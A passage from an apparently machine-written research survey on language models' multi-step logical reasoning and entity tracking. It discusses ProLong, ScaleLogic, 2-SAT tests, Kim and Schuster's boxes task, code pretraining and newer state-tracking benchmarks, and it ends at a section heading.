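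Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models in effect give up once a chain becomes too long to follow. The models' output lengths give this some support. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. At depth 22, that is fewer than four tokens per statement in the proof, so the models must have checked most statements without writing them down, or skipped them.

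Ordinary mistakes could also produce the bias. Overlooking a single fact makes a provable query look unprovable, because every branch of the proof must succeed, but it doesn't change the answer to an unprovable query. Rare errors add up, as they do on ProofGrid's longest proofs. A solver whose only mistake was to miss one rule in a thousand would complete 91% of the proofs at depth 10 but only 9% at depth 22. It would still reject every unprovable query, so it would score about 54% at depth 22 without ever giving up.

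GPT-5.5's wrong rejections fit this second account fairly well. It typically began the chain correctly, then wrongly claimed that the theory lacked some fact or any rule to support it. Both things probably happen, in different proportions in different models.

### Correct answers with the wrong missing fact

At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked whether it had identified the missing fact. It had in 34 cases, but in 21 it named a statement that was provable. In 15 it gave a vague or incomplete argument, and in 14 it gave only the answer.

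The 21 wrong explanations are the clearest evidence that GPT-5.5 can reach the right answer without a sound derivation. The bare and vague answers are harder to interpret, because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, which can leave out steps. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 itself to extract the reasons from these summaries, and checked 10% of the problems by hand.

GPT-5.5 traced the failure to its source in 34 of the unprovable problems, about a third. Each query needs about 3,200 facts, so a model that guessed would almost never name the one that the generator had altered.

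DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full reasoning is public, so its results are easier to interpret. It mentioned the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct rejections. In most of these cases, it seems to have been right because it rejected nearly everything.

### Separating depth from length

Deeper ProLong problems are also longer, with a correlation of 0.97 between depth and length, so the main results can't show whether models fail because the chain of rules is long or because they have to navigate a large theory.

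Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 new theories, each with a maximum depth of 10, and asked queries of several depths about each one. In the small theory above, for example, p(o1,o2) has depth 2, q(o2,o1) has depth 1, and t(o1) has depth 0. All queries about a theory come with the same text, so the length of the text stays fixed while the depth changes. They asked 600 queries in total, both provable and unprovable, at six depths. The table shows the average accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B and the two Qwen3.5 models.

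| Depth of query | Tokens, original theories | Accuracy, original theories | Accuracy, shared theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

(Accuracy in percent. The shared theories have a median of 2,604 tokens at every depth.)

At depth 0, the model only has to look up one fact. Putting that fact in a theory of about 2,600 tokens instead of 133 lowered accuracy by nearly 14 points. Within the shared theories, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered it by another 17 points. Over this range, theory length and depth reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

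The drop at depth 0 is surprisingly large for such a simple task. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the four models, did worst on the shared theories, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by far the largest, also did slightly worse than average.

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a right answer. On the original problems, the coefficient was −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth, and only the length coefficient was statistically significant. But depth and length rose together so closely in those problems that a regression can't reliably separate their effects. On the shared theories, where depth and length were uncorrelated, the coefficients were −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, and both were significant. An increase of one standard deviation in length (measured on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 0.58, and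 an increase of one standard deviation in depth multiplied them by about 0.70.

The sizes of these coefficients depend on how much each factor varied. Depth ranged from 0 to 10, but the shared theories all had the same maximum depth, so their lengths must have varied much less than in the full test. It is safer to conclude that both factors matter than that one matters one and a half times as much as the other.

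The experiment also doesn't separate depth from proof size. A query at depth 10 needs both a longer chain and many more branches than a query at depth 2. To isolate the effect of chain length, researchers would need theories whose rules don't branch.

### The output limit and the use of tools

Most of the models could write up to 64,000 tokens per problem, and the Qwen models up to 82,000. The two Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before they reached an answer, even at depth 10, so their scores partly reflect the limit.

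*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) raises the same concern about an earlier set of puzzles. The number of steps needed to solve some of those puzzles grows exponentially, so models may have failed because they ran out of tokens, not because they couldn't reason. On ProLong, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 11 tokens for each statement in a depth-22 proof, which is barely enough to write them all down. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger limit might raise the scores, especially on the deepest problems.

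The 64,000-token limit can't explain the failures that begin soon after depth 10, at least for models that normally write fewer than 20,000 tokens. At depth 10, the limit allows about 280 tokens for each statement.

The prompt told the models to think step by step and did not mention tools. The paper doesn't say whether tools were available, but the scores suggest that the models didn't use a Prolog interpreter, since a model using one could have copied the theory into it and scored higher.

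*PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a tool for running Prolog helps on English problems similar to RuleTaker's, with depths of 2 to 5. On a subset chosen because its rules treat negation in an unusual way, two reasoning models without tools scored 95% and 94%, while models that translated the problems into Prolog and ran them scored 100% and 99%. Translation is the hard part of that process, and ProLong doesn't require it because its theories are already in Prolog. ProLong scores therefore measure what models can work out unaided, and we can infer little from them about a system that can run code.

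### Training a small model on longer proofs

Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not learned a general method of backward chaining. Wang and colleagues tested whether training lets a model handle deeper proofs. They used ScaleLogic, the generator that sets proof depth and the kind of logic independently. Each problem has four candidate conclusions, exactly one of them provable, so guessing scores 25%.

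The break in each wrong candidate's proof can fall anywhere, so a model can't learn to check just one position. The generator also picks new made-up names for the properties in every problem and shuffles the sentences and candidates. Wang and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check 1,000 problems from each configuration and found no wrong labels.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was correct and in the required format, but the individual steps earned none. Training made the model more likely to write like its rewarded attempts.

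In the simplest logic, where each rule has one condition, the model reached 90% accuracy on a mixture of depths from 1 to 96 after 80 training steps. A small model can therefore handle a long chain that doesn't branch. Much of ProLong's difficulty at depth 10 probably comes from branching, since a proof at that depth uses about 95 rules.

Wang and colleagues also found that prompt length did not reliably predict how much training a problem type needed. The depth-96 problems had prompts of about 3,000 tokens. Problems in the richest logic, with "and", "not", "or" and "for all", needed more training (98 steps), although their prompts averaged 744 tokens and their maximum depth was only 8. Length mattered about as much as depth on ProLong, but that study measured how often existing models fail, whereas this one measured how much training a model needs. Training on thousands of similar prompts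 may also teach a model to locate the relevant information in them.

The results agree more closely with ProLong's on depths beyond those in training. Two models trained in the richest logic, one up to depth 12 and the other up to depth 14, fell to chance at about three times their training depth, even when allowed to write 32,768 tokens. Training on deeper problems extended the range roughly in proportion, but no model learned a procedure that worked at every depth. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long proofs are not fundamental to the transformer architecture. Their results support this in that they found no depth at which training stopped helping, but the amount of training needed rises quickly with depth in the richest logic. Doubling the depth took about six times as much training, or about five times as much when training started with shallow problems and gradually added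 deeper ones.

Models without this training declined at depths similar to those in ProLong. Wang and colleagues gave six larger models 30 problems at each depth in the richest logic. GPT-4o was near chance by depth 8. The reasoning models stayed above chance at greater depths but declined markedly beyond depth 12, and only Qwen3.5-397B was still above chance at depth 32. The small trained model scored 40% at depth 28, which only Qwen3.5-397B matched. These comparisons are rough because there were so few problems at each depth, and the small model had an advantage because it was trained on problems from the same generator.

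Wang and colleagues tested whether a model that scores high after training has also become a better reasoner in general. They compared several ways of training on the same problems in the richest logic, up to depth 8, and tested each model on new ScaleLogic problems and on eight ordinary benchmarks in mathematics and science.

| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average on ordinary benchmarks |
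|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Imitating correct written proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |
| Random rewards | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| Rewards for the answer format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 |

(Percentages correct.)

The model trained to imitate correct proofs scored highest on ScaleLogic, but its scores on the other tests fell by half. The model rewarded for correct answers improved on ScaleLogic and on the other tests, so anyone choosing between them by ScaleLogic scores alone would have chosen the wrong one.

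The model rewarded for correct answers also wrote mostly sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check 1,768 of its responses with the right answer. About 95% of the statements in them followed from the theory, and in 89% of the responses, the earlier statements were enough to prove the final answer. GPT-5.5's share of correct explanations was much lower (34 of 84), but that check was more demanding. The ScaleLogic problems were far shorter, the model had trained on similar ones, and the right answer always had a proof that the model could write out, whereas GPT-5.5 had to find the one missing fact among thousands.

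### Problems of the same size with different structures

ProLong's theories get larger as they get deeper, but they all have the same general structure. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, kept the number of statements fixed and varied the structure. They used 2-SAT, a relative of 3-SAT in which each statement requires at least one of two possibilities to hold, such as "Either Ann is on the Blue team or Bob is on the Red team". Everyone is on one team or the other, so this is equivalent to the rule "if Ann is Red, then Bob is Red". A set of such statements is therefore a network of if-then rules, and the model has to say whether any assignment of people to teams satisfies them all.

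No assignment satisfies the rules when either color for one person leads to a contradiction. Suppose that if Ann is Red then Bob is Red, and if Bob is Red then Ann is Blue, so Ann can't be Red. Suppose also that if Ann is Blue then Carl is Red, and if Carl is Red then Ann is Red, so she can't be Blue either. Es-sebbani and colleagues called this type of problem an implication cycle and made the cycles longer by adding people.

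The other main types all have solutions. In one, most people must be on either the same team as some other person or the opposite team. In another, pairs of statements force certain people onto a particular team. In the last, a single statement links two separate groups, one that needs enough Red members and one that needs enough Blue members.

Es-sebbani and colleagues tested seven open models, all older than those in the ProLong study. When a model answered that a solution existed, it also had to give one, which a program checked. The table shows the results for two of the strongest models on problems with about 50 statements.

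| Type of problem | GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | GPT-OSS-120B, valid solution | Qwen3-Next-80B, yes or no | Qwen3-Next-80B, valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication cycle | 56.7 | none exists | 81.7 | none exists |
| Same or opposite teams | 100 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 8.3 |
| Forced teams | 100 | 98.3 | 100 | 76.7 |
| Two linked groups | 100 | 83.3 | 100 | 61.7 |

(Percentages correct.)

GPT-OSS-120B correctly said that a solution existed for every solvable problem in the table, but it found a valid one for 98.3% of the problems with forced teams and only 8.3% of those with same or opposite teams. The number of statements is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the yes-or-no scores do not show the difference. As with GPT-5.5's explanations on ProLong, many right answers were not supported by sound reasoning.

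Longer implication cycles were harder, in line with ProLong. GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.7% on cycles with 5 statements, 93.3% with 20 and 40% with 100. None of its outputs hit the 32,768-token limit, so the limit doesn't explain the decline. It did affect some other models, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose limit was half as long, reached it on 30.5% of all problems.

The errors on these cycles appear to run in the opposite direction from those on ProLong, where models were too ready to say no. GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes on the cycles consisted of saying that a solution existed when none did. Llama-3.3-70B did this on 88.3% of the unsolvable problems, and the other six models on 10.5% to 34%.

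Both biases may arise because a model that loses track of the chain or cycle gives the answer that fits an unsuccessful search. On ProLong, it has found no proof, so it answers "unprovable". On an implication cycle, it has found no contradiction, so it answers that a solution exists. If this is right, the bias towards "unprovable" does not reflect a general preference for negative answers, and a test designer could reverse it by changing the question.

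Irrelevant material had a less consistent effect. Es-sebbani and colleagues added statements about people unconnected to the main problem. This significantly lowered scores on all the solvable types, much as longer theories did on ProLong, but had no significant effect on implication cycles, which most resemble ProLong's chains. However, they added only 25 statements to 75, whereas ProLong's shared theories were about 20 times as long as the original ones at depth 0.

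Models scored about the same whether the statements were about teams, party guests or locked doors, as long as each followed a fixed template. Accuracy fell by about 25 points when another language model hid this structure by rewriting every statement as a short passage in a spy, heist or detective story. ProLong gave its models clean Prolog notation, so they would probably do worse on the same theories in ordinary prose.

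## The boxes task: tracking objects as they are moved

Entity tracking deals with worlds that change as the text goes on, unlike the fixed worlds of RuleTaker and its successors. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for evidence that language models track these changes. Their probes correctly read the state of about three-quarters of the objects from the models' internal activations. Kim and Schuster found that nearly all of this success came from cases where there was hardly anything to track, and they built the boxes task to separate such cases from the rest.

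### Beakers that stayed the same

Li and colleagues' main test, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of colored liquid and gives instructions for pouring, draining and mixing them. If the first beaker holds one unit of green liquid and the third holds three units of red, pouring the third into the first and mixing leaves four units of brown in the first and nothing in the third. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two transformers, BART and T5, to predict the next instruction, then trained a probe to read the contents of each beaker from the activations. The probe got 75.0% of the beakers right with BART and 75.5% with T5. It got all seven right only 7.6% of the time with BART and 14.3% with T5.

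Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so most beakers are usually unchanged. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beaker states in the data were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, a beaker that started with liquid ended up empty. A model can often get these right from a single instruction, such as "Drain the fourth beaker", without knowing what the beaker held. Only the remaining 12.4% require a model to combine the starting contents with later instructions.

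The probe was right in 86.8% of the trivial cases and 3.1% of the others, so its overall accuracy was

0.876 × 86.8% + 0.124 × 3.1% = 76.0% + 0.4% = 76.4%,

which is close to the figures that Li and colleagues reported. The non-trivial cases contributed less than half a point. A program that recognized every emptied beaker and otherwise repeated the starting contents would have scored 87.6%, well above the probe.

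Li and colleagues' other evidence has similar weaknesses. They also used TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games, where their probe scored 96.9% with T5. But some statements were true in every game (the chest of drawers was always in the bedroom), and always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 88.5%. In another experiment, they took T5's activations for a beaker from a text in which an instruction drained it, and inserted them into T5's processing of a different text. The instruction that T5 predicted next was then much more likely to be consistent with both texts. However, the activations always came from an empty beaker, so the result shows that the word "drain" affected them, but it doesn't show that T5 represents the contents of beakers in general.

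The reanalysis doesn't show that BART and T5 were unable to track changes, because Alchemy also requires addition and some knowledge of how colors mix. A model that lacked either could fail. Kim and Schuster therefore treated the question as open and designed a new test.

### Requirements for a fairer test

Kim and Schuster set four requirements for the test. The first is that the final states should not resemble patterns common in ordinary text, so the test puts arbitrary objects in numbered boxes. The second is that no single word or phrase should reveal a final state, so the test has no operation like "drain", which would let a model ignore everything that happened to a box earlier.

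The other two requirements concern any examples a model sees before the test, whether in training or in a prompt. These examples should share few words with the test problems, and a model should not be able to answer by filling slots. If a training problem and a test problem had the same layout and differed only in their nouns, a model could reuse the old answer with the new nouns. To prevent this, Kim and Schuster gave each starting layout a signature listing the number of objects in each box. For example, 2111111 means two objects in the first box and one in each of the others. No signature appears in both the training and the test data. The basic version of the test still uses the same wording in the training and test data, so only the reworded versions fully meet the requirement about shared words.

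The generator creates seven boxes that hold up to three objects each and start with about two on average. It takes the objects from a list of 100 common nouns for things that could fit in a box, such as "book", "rock" and "brain". It then draws 12 random operations, each of which moves objects between boxes, removes them, or adds new ones. Every operation must be possible in the current state, so the program never moves a book out of a box that doesn't contain it.

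Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 of these scenarios. They asked about all seven boxes at the start and after each of the 12 operations, which gives 91 questions per scenario and 200,200 in total. Each question contains the text up to that point, followed by an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box 2 contains". An answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others, in any order.

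A transformer can attend to every earlier sentence when it answers, so the fair comparison is with a person who can reread the text. Few people could remember the contents of seven boxes after hearing a scenario once, but Kim and Schuster report that they had no trouble when they could reread it. They did not test other people.

### One scenario worked by hand

One of Kim and Schuster's examples gives the starting contents of the boxes, followed by five operations. The painting starts in Box 0, the bell in Box 1, the guitar in Box 2, and the egg, mirror and sheet in Box 3. The chemical starts in Box 4, the disk and wire in Box 5, and the glass and knife in Box 6.

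| Operation | New contents | Boxes that match their starting contents |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 7 |
| Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4 | Box 6: knife. Box 4: chemical, glass | 5 |
| Put the gift into Box 5 | Box 5: disk, wire, gift | 4 |
| Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6 | Box 2: nothing. Box 6: knife, guitar | 3 |
| Put the milk into Box 4 | Box 4: chemical, glass, milk | 3 |
| Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3 | Box 3: egg | 2 |

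If the question is about Box 6, the answer is the guitar and the knife. Two of the five operations affected that box, so a model has to apply both to the starting contents and ignore the other three.

The last column adds up to 24. The test has asked 42 questions so far, so a model that ignored every operation would have answered 57% of them correctly. An overall average would therefore be a poor measure of tracking. Kim and Schuster instead report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box. They also report separately on boxes that still have, or have regained, their starting contents. If the next operation had moved the glass back to Box 6 and another had taken the guitar out, four operations would have affected the box, but repeating its starting contents would still be correct. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with the same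 problem by comparing models with a "stateless" program that ignores all updates.

Kim and Schuster also compare the models with a random baseline that is much harder to beat than blind guessing. It names zero to three objects, chosen only from those that have appeared in the same clause as the box. For Box 6 these are the glass, the knife and the guitar. If each number of objects is equally likely, the baseline has a 1 in 12 chance of answering "the guitar and the knife", compared with 1 in 312 if it chose from all 13 objects in the scenario. A model that beats this baseline must therefore do more than link objects with the boxes they appear beside.

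### Prompted models in 2023

Kim and Schuster first tested models that had no training on the task. The prompt gave an instruction and two worked examples, one with no operations and one with six. The GPT models listed the final contents of all seven boxes. The Flan-T5 models tended to stop after the first box, so Kim and Schuster asked them about one box at a time. The prompt did not ask for intermediate states, so these results measure tracking without written reasoning.

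The two Flan-T5 models, with 250 million and 3 billion parameters, mostly repeated the starting contents. They did well on boxes whose contents matched the starting state and scored close to zero on the others. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, also tended to repeat the starting contents, but did so less often as more operations affected the box. The operations evidently influenced its answers but did not lead it to the right ones.

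Only text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, consistently beat the random baseline on boxes that had changed. Its accuracy fell with each additional operation, but after seven operations on the same box it still gave the exact contents more than 25% of the time. It did slightly worse without the two worked examples. GPT-4, which came out while the work was under way, did considerably better than text-davinci-003, though its accuracy also fell with more operations. All these models are now several generations old, and their scores are mainly of interest for the contrast between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which led to the hypothesis about code described below.

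### Different wording and missing names

A model might do well in the basic version by imitating the two worked examples. To test for this, Kim and Schuster rewrote the examples to describe lettered containers and unusual objects such as a furby, with sentences like "Take the furby out of Container A". The test problems kept the original wording, and the two sets of templates and object names shared only the words "the" and "into". The accuracy of text-davinci-003 fell only slightly, and only when more than two operations affected the box, so it can't have relied much on copying the examples.

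Another weakness of the basic version is that it names an object every time the object moves, so a reader could find the guitar by looking for the last sentence that mentions it. Kim and Schuster therefore added an operation that moves everything in a box without naming it. In one scenario, Box 2 contains the tea and Box 6 is empty before an instruction to move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6. The instruction doesn't mention the tea, so a model has to work out what Box 2 contained at that moment. In a longer scenario, this could depend on several earlier operations.

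In the other harder version, several objects share a noun and differ by an adjective. In one scenario, Box 0 contains a red guitar and Box 2 a blue one. The instruction is only to move "the guitar" from Box 2 to Box 6, because Box 2 contains just one guitar. The correct answer for Box 6 must include "the blue guitar", which again requires knowing the contents of Box 2 at the time of the move.

On both versions, text-davinci-003 beat the random baseline when there were only a few operations, but its performance fell rapidly toward the baseline as the number of operations grew. GPT-4 again did considerably better. These results are stronger evidence of tracking than those from the basic version, because a model can no longer find the answer by searching for the last mention of an object. They also show that text-davinci-003 had only a limited ability to track objects.

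### Fine-tuning a smaller model

Kim and Schuster next asked whether a small model could learn the task. They fine-tuned T5-base on 990 scenarios and tested it on another 990 that differed from the training set in several ways.

| Version | How the test problems differed from the training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Different starting layouts | Nearly perfect |
| New objects | Different object names | Slightly lower |
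| Longer sequences | Up to 12 operations, after training on at most 2 | Above 45% even on longer sequences |
| Rewording | Different object names and sentence forms | Much lower, but above the random baseline |
| Rewording and longer sequences | Both of the differences above | No better than the random baseline |
| Moving all contents, or ambiguous names | Different starting layouts | Slightly below perfect |

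The drop in performance on longer sequences resembles what happened when Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa on shallow proofs and tested it on deeper ones. But part of the drop may be due to a smaller training set, because limiting the training scenarios to two operations also cut the number of training questions from 90,090 to 20,790.

Rewording hurt T5 far more than it hurt text-davinci-003. T5 had been trained on tens of thousands of questions in one wording and had apparently become specialized to it. With just two examples in its prompt, text-davinci-003 relied on the English it had already learned.

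Even when Kim and Schuster included the two harder kinds of operation in training, T5 made nearly all its mistakes on questions that depended on them. The sentences describing these operations can be understood only by knowing the current state.

Kim and Schuster also trained T5 from random parameters, without pretraining. It did much worse than the pretrained T5 and almost always answered that the box was empty. They concluded that pretraining is crucial for learning the task. However, they trained T5 for only one pass through the data, which may be too little for a network that has to learn to read English from scratch. Pretraining could have given T5 some ability to track objects, or only the ability to read the sentences and copy nouns from them.

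### Does training on code help?

OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 on a mixture of text and code and tuned it with human feedback, and either could explain the contrast with GPT-3. Kim and Schuster compared six models to separate the two possible causes. Two of the three GPT-3 models had further training on human demonstrations but little code. One of the three GPT-3.5 models, code-davinci-002, had training on code but no human feedback. All the GPT-3.5 models, including code-davinci-002, outperformed the GPT-3 models, which suggested that training on code was the cause.

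Kim and Schuster suggested that code may train a model to track changes more directly than ordinary text does. A program repeatedly changes the values of its variables, and predicting the next line often requires knowing their current values. But OpenAI had published little about how these models differed, so the comparison could not rule out other causes.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested the idea on open models whose training is better documented. They compared pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version that its developers had trained further on code. They used the basic boxes task with the same two worked examples, and forced the models' output into the required format because small models often left out boxes.

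| Base model and code model | Parameters | Effect of the additional code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 7 billion | Small gain, mostly with 0 or 1 operations |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 13 billion | Clear gain, including with 0 operations |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 70 billion | Clear gain with 1 or more operations |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder | 7 billion | Clear gain |
| Gemma and CodeGemma | 8 billion | Small gain with 1 or 2 operations |

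The 7-billion-parameter Llama models did not beat the random baseline on any question that involved an operation on the box, and the Gemma models did not beat it when there were more than two operations. Size seems to matter, since Code Llama improved on Llama 2 much more at 13 and 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The amount of code probably matters too. DeepSeek-Coder is as small as the smallest Code Llama, but its additional training covered 2 trillion tokens, compared with 500 billion for Code Llama.

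To see whether any highly structured text would do, Kim and colleagues also tested models with additional training in mathematics. The gains were small or absent. Llemma, a mathematical version of Code Llama with 34 billion parameters, scored 47.9% on questions with at least one operation, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama itself. Another comparison shows why overall averages are misleading on this test:

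| Model | All questions | No operations on the box | One or more operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 28.7 | 97.9 | 4.3 |
| FLoat 7B, with additional arithmetic training | 27.6 | 89.3 | 5.9 |

(Percentages correct.)

Llama has the higher average because it is better at copying the starting contents. FLoat is slightly better at the questions that require tracking, but neither model beats the random baseline on them.

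Training models to follow instructions and hold conversations helped the base models more than the code models. The best model overall was the instruction-tuned version of Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on code as well. It scored 64.9% on questions with at least one operation.

These pairs are much better evidence than the comparison of OpenAI's models, but they don't completely isolate the effect of code. Every code model also had more training than its partner, and the study has no base model given the same amount of extra ordinary text. The mathematical models are a partial check, since another 120 billion tokens did little for DeepSeek-Math, but that model had already trained on code, and some of the other mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets.

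In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty (2024) ran a more tightly controlled experiment on other tasks, training models from scratch on mixtures of text and code. One setting fixed the total amount of data, and the other fixed the amount of text. More code improved performance in mathematics and in tasks with structured output, such as translating sentences into a formal notation, but could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. Code therefore seems to help, but only on certain kinds of task.

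*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) argues that the format of the boxes task makes it closer to executing a program than to understanding ordinary language. The paper reports tracking in much smaller models when the text was a short story (covered in a later section). If this argument is right, code may have helped models on the boxes task partly by making them familiar with long lists of terse commands.

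### A version that untrained models can pass

BabyLM, a competition for models trained on about as many words as a child hears, includes a version of the boxes task that compares the probabilities a model assigns to several possible answers and counts the most probable one as its choice. Very small models can be tested this way because they don't have to write an answer, but the method has introduced a new problem.

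Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, found that untrained models with random parameters scored about 42%, far above the nominal chance level. These were masked models, which are normally trained to fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text. Their accuracy was lowest on questions with no operations and highest on those with five, the reverse of the expected pattern. Bylinina attributes this to how the scoring method interacts with the length and word frequency of the answers.

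*Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) gives similar figures. An untrained model scored 41.7%, the best trained model the researchers submitted scored 44.2%, and one of the competition's trained baselines scored 34.6%. Without the untrained model for comparison, 44.2% could look like evidence of tracking. Kim and Schuster's random baseline would not have exposed the problem, because it is based on guessing objects and does not reflect this scoring method. Bylinina now runs every such test on an untrained model first.

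### Scores of newer models

Frontier models from 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published scores on the original boxes task. The most detailed recent results are for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested it in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a study of how models arrive at their answers, which the next section covers. They changed the wording slightly, so the text begins "The apple is in Box 0" instead of naming the box first.

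| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 28.8 | 56.3 | 26.5 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 49.7 | 26.4 |
| Instructions | 75.2 | 42.0 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| Two worked examples | 91.3 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 57.3 |

(Percentages correct, by number of operations on the box in question.)

Given two worked examples, Llama 3.1 was right 57% of the time after seven operations, about twice the minimum reported for text-davinci-003. The comparison is rough because the wording differed and Tang and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1.

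The prompt strongly affected scores. With one operation, the same model scored 28.8% without examples and 91.3% with them. One likely reason is that the shortest prompt ends with the words "contains the", which leaves no natural way to say that a box is empty. Tang and colleagues found that empty boxes accounted for many of Code Llama's errors with this prompt. A low score can therefore mean that the model lost track of the objects or that the prompt made the right answer hard to express. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) also found large effects of formatting and recommends testing each model in several formats.

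Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested newer models on a related task that replaces boxes with scores. Three people start with some points, and three to seven operations add, remove or transfer points. The model must then give one person's final total. Hou and colleagues discarded problems in which that total was the same as at the start, so repeating the starting value never worked.

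Hou and colleagues first told the models to answer with only a number and limited them to 16 tokens, which left almost no room for written steps. The 18 models averaged 84.9% on single additions and subtractions but 31.7% on these problems. Accuracy fell from 52.4% when one operation affected the person in question to 18.2% when four or more did. They then raised the limit to 512 tokens and told the models to think step by step on the same problems.

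| Model | Number only | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60 |

(Correct answers out of 60.)

The average over all 18 models rose to 88.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of zero probably reflects its compliance with the format more than its tracking, since it ran past the 16-token limit on all 140 of the study's longer problems. GPT-5.2's results are clearer evidence about tracking. With its reasoning mode turned off, it handled up to seven operations well, but no model exceeded 10% accuracy with 50 or more.

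The points task is easier than the boxes task in that the order of the additions and subtractions doesn't affect the total, but it requires arithmetic, which the boxes task does not. Hou and colleagues tried simpler problems in which each update gives the new location of something, and the models averaged 89% on these even without written steps. The latest update alone is enough to answer such problems, whereas a person's points depend on all the updates that affected them. A box's contents are more like the points, since several objects can enter and leave one at a time.

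A boxes scenario has only 12 operations, so a current model that writes down the state after each one would probably make few mistakes. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* already reports accuracy near 100% for GPT-4o on related tasks. A test needs far more operations to challenge newer models.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built such a test from simulated warehouse and software logs. Parcels or other items occupy 16 slots, and 2,048 operations move them between slots. The log entries name the slots but not the items, as in Kim and Schuster's version with unnamed contents. For example, one entry rotates the contents of four slots. At the end, the model has to say what is in one slot.

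GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. The output limit cut off another nine of Opus's responses. If each slot holds one item, guessing would give two or three correct answers. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots, so they understood the questions but failed to work through the log correctly. Both companies have since released stronger models.

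As with long proofs, rare mistakes could account for these scores. If each operation rotates four randomly chosen slots out of 16, tracing the contents of one slot means following about 512 moves. A model that averaged one mistake per 640 moves would finish without an error about 45% of the time, which is Opus's score.

Guo and colleagues also examined models' wrong answers, using simpler texts that repeatedly assign a new value to the same variable. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 331 were earlier values of the right variable. Flan-T5 similarly repeated the starting contents of boxes, but here the outdated value can come from any point in the text. When the text contained 256 earlier values, GPT-4o gave an outdated one on 32 of 36 prompts, even after brief written reasoning, while GPT-5 answered all 36 correctly.

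In a smaller experiment with the logs, some operations took effect only after a confirmation on a later line. Opus 4.8 got 12 of 17 questions right, compared with 16 of 17 when each change appeared in the log where it happened. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence that the delay itself makes tracking harder.

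## How models arrive at answers in the boxes task

A model can solve the boxes task either by keeping a running record of all seven boxes as it reads or by gathering the relevant information only after it reaches the question. Tang and colleagues examined the activations of three open models to find out which method they use. The researchers then used the results to design problems that they predicted the models would get wrong, and the models often did.

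The three models were Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, Code Llama with 13 billion and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Each had to continue the text directly, without worked examples or written reasoning. Most of the experiments used Code Llama, which takes less compute to run than Llama 3.1 but does badly in this setting. After one operation on a box, it listed the exact contents only 12.6% of the time, excluding empty boxes. It named a correct object first much more often, on 91% of problems with a single "put" and 84% of those with a single "remove". Tang and colleagues mostly analyzed problems where the first object was right, so their account explains how the model finds an object better than why the full list is so often wrong.

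### Probes for one box and for all seven

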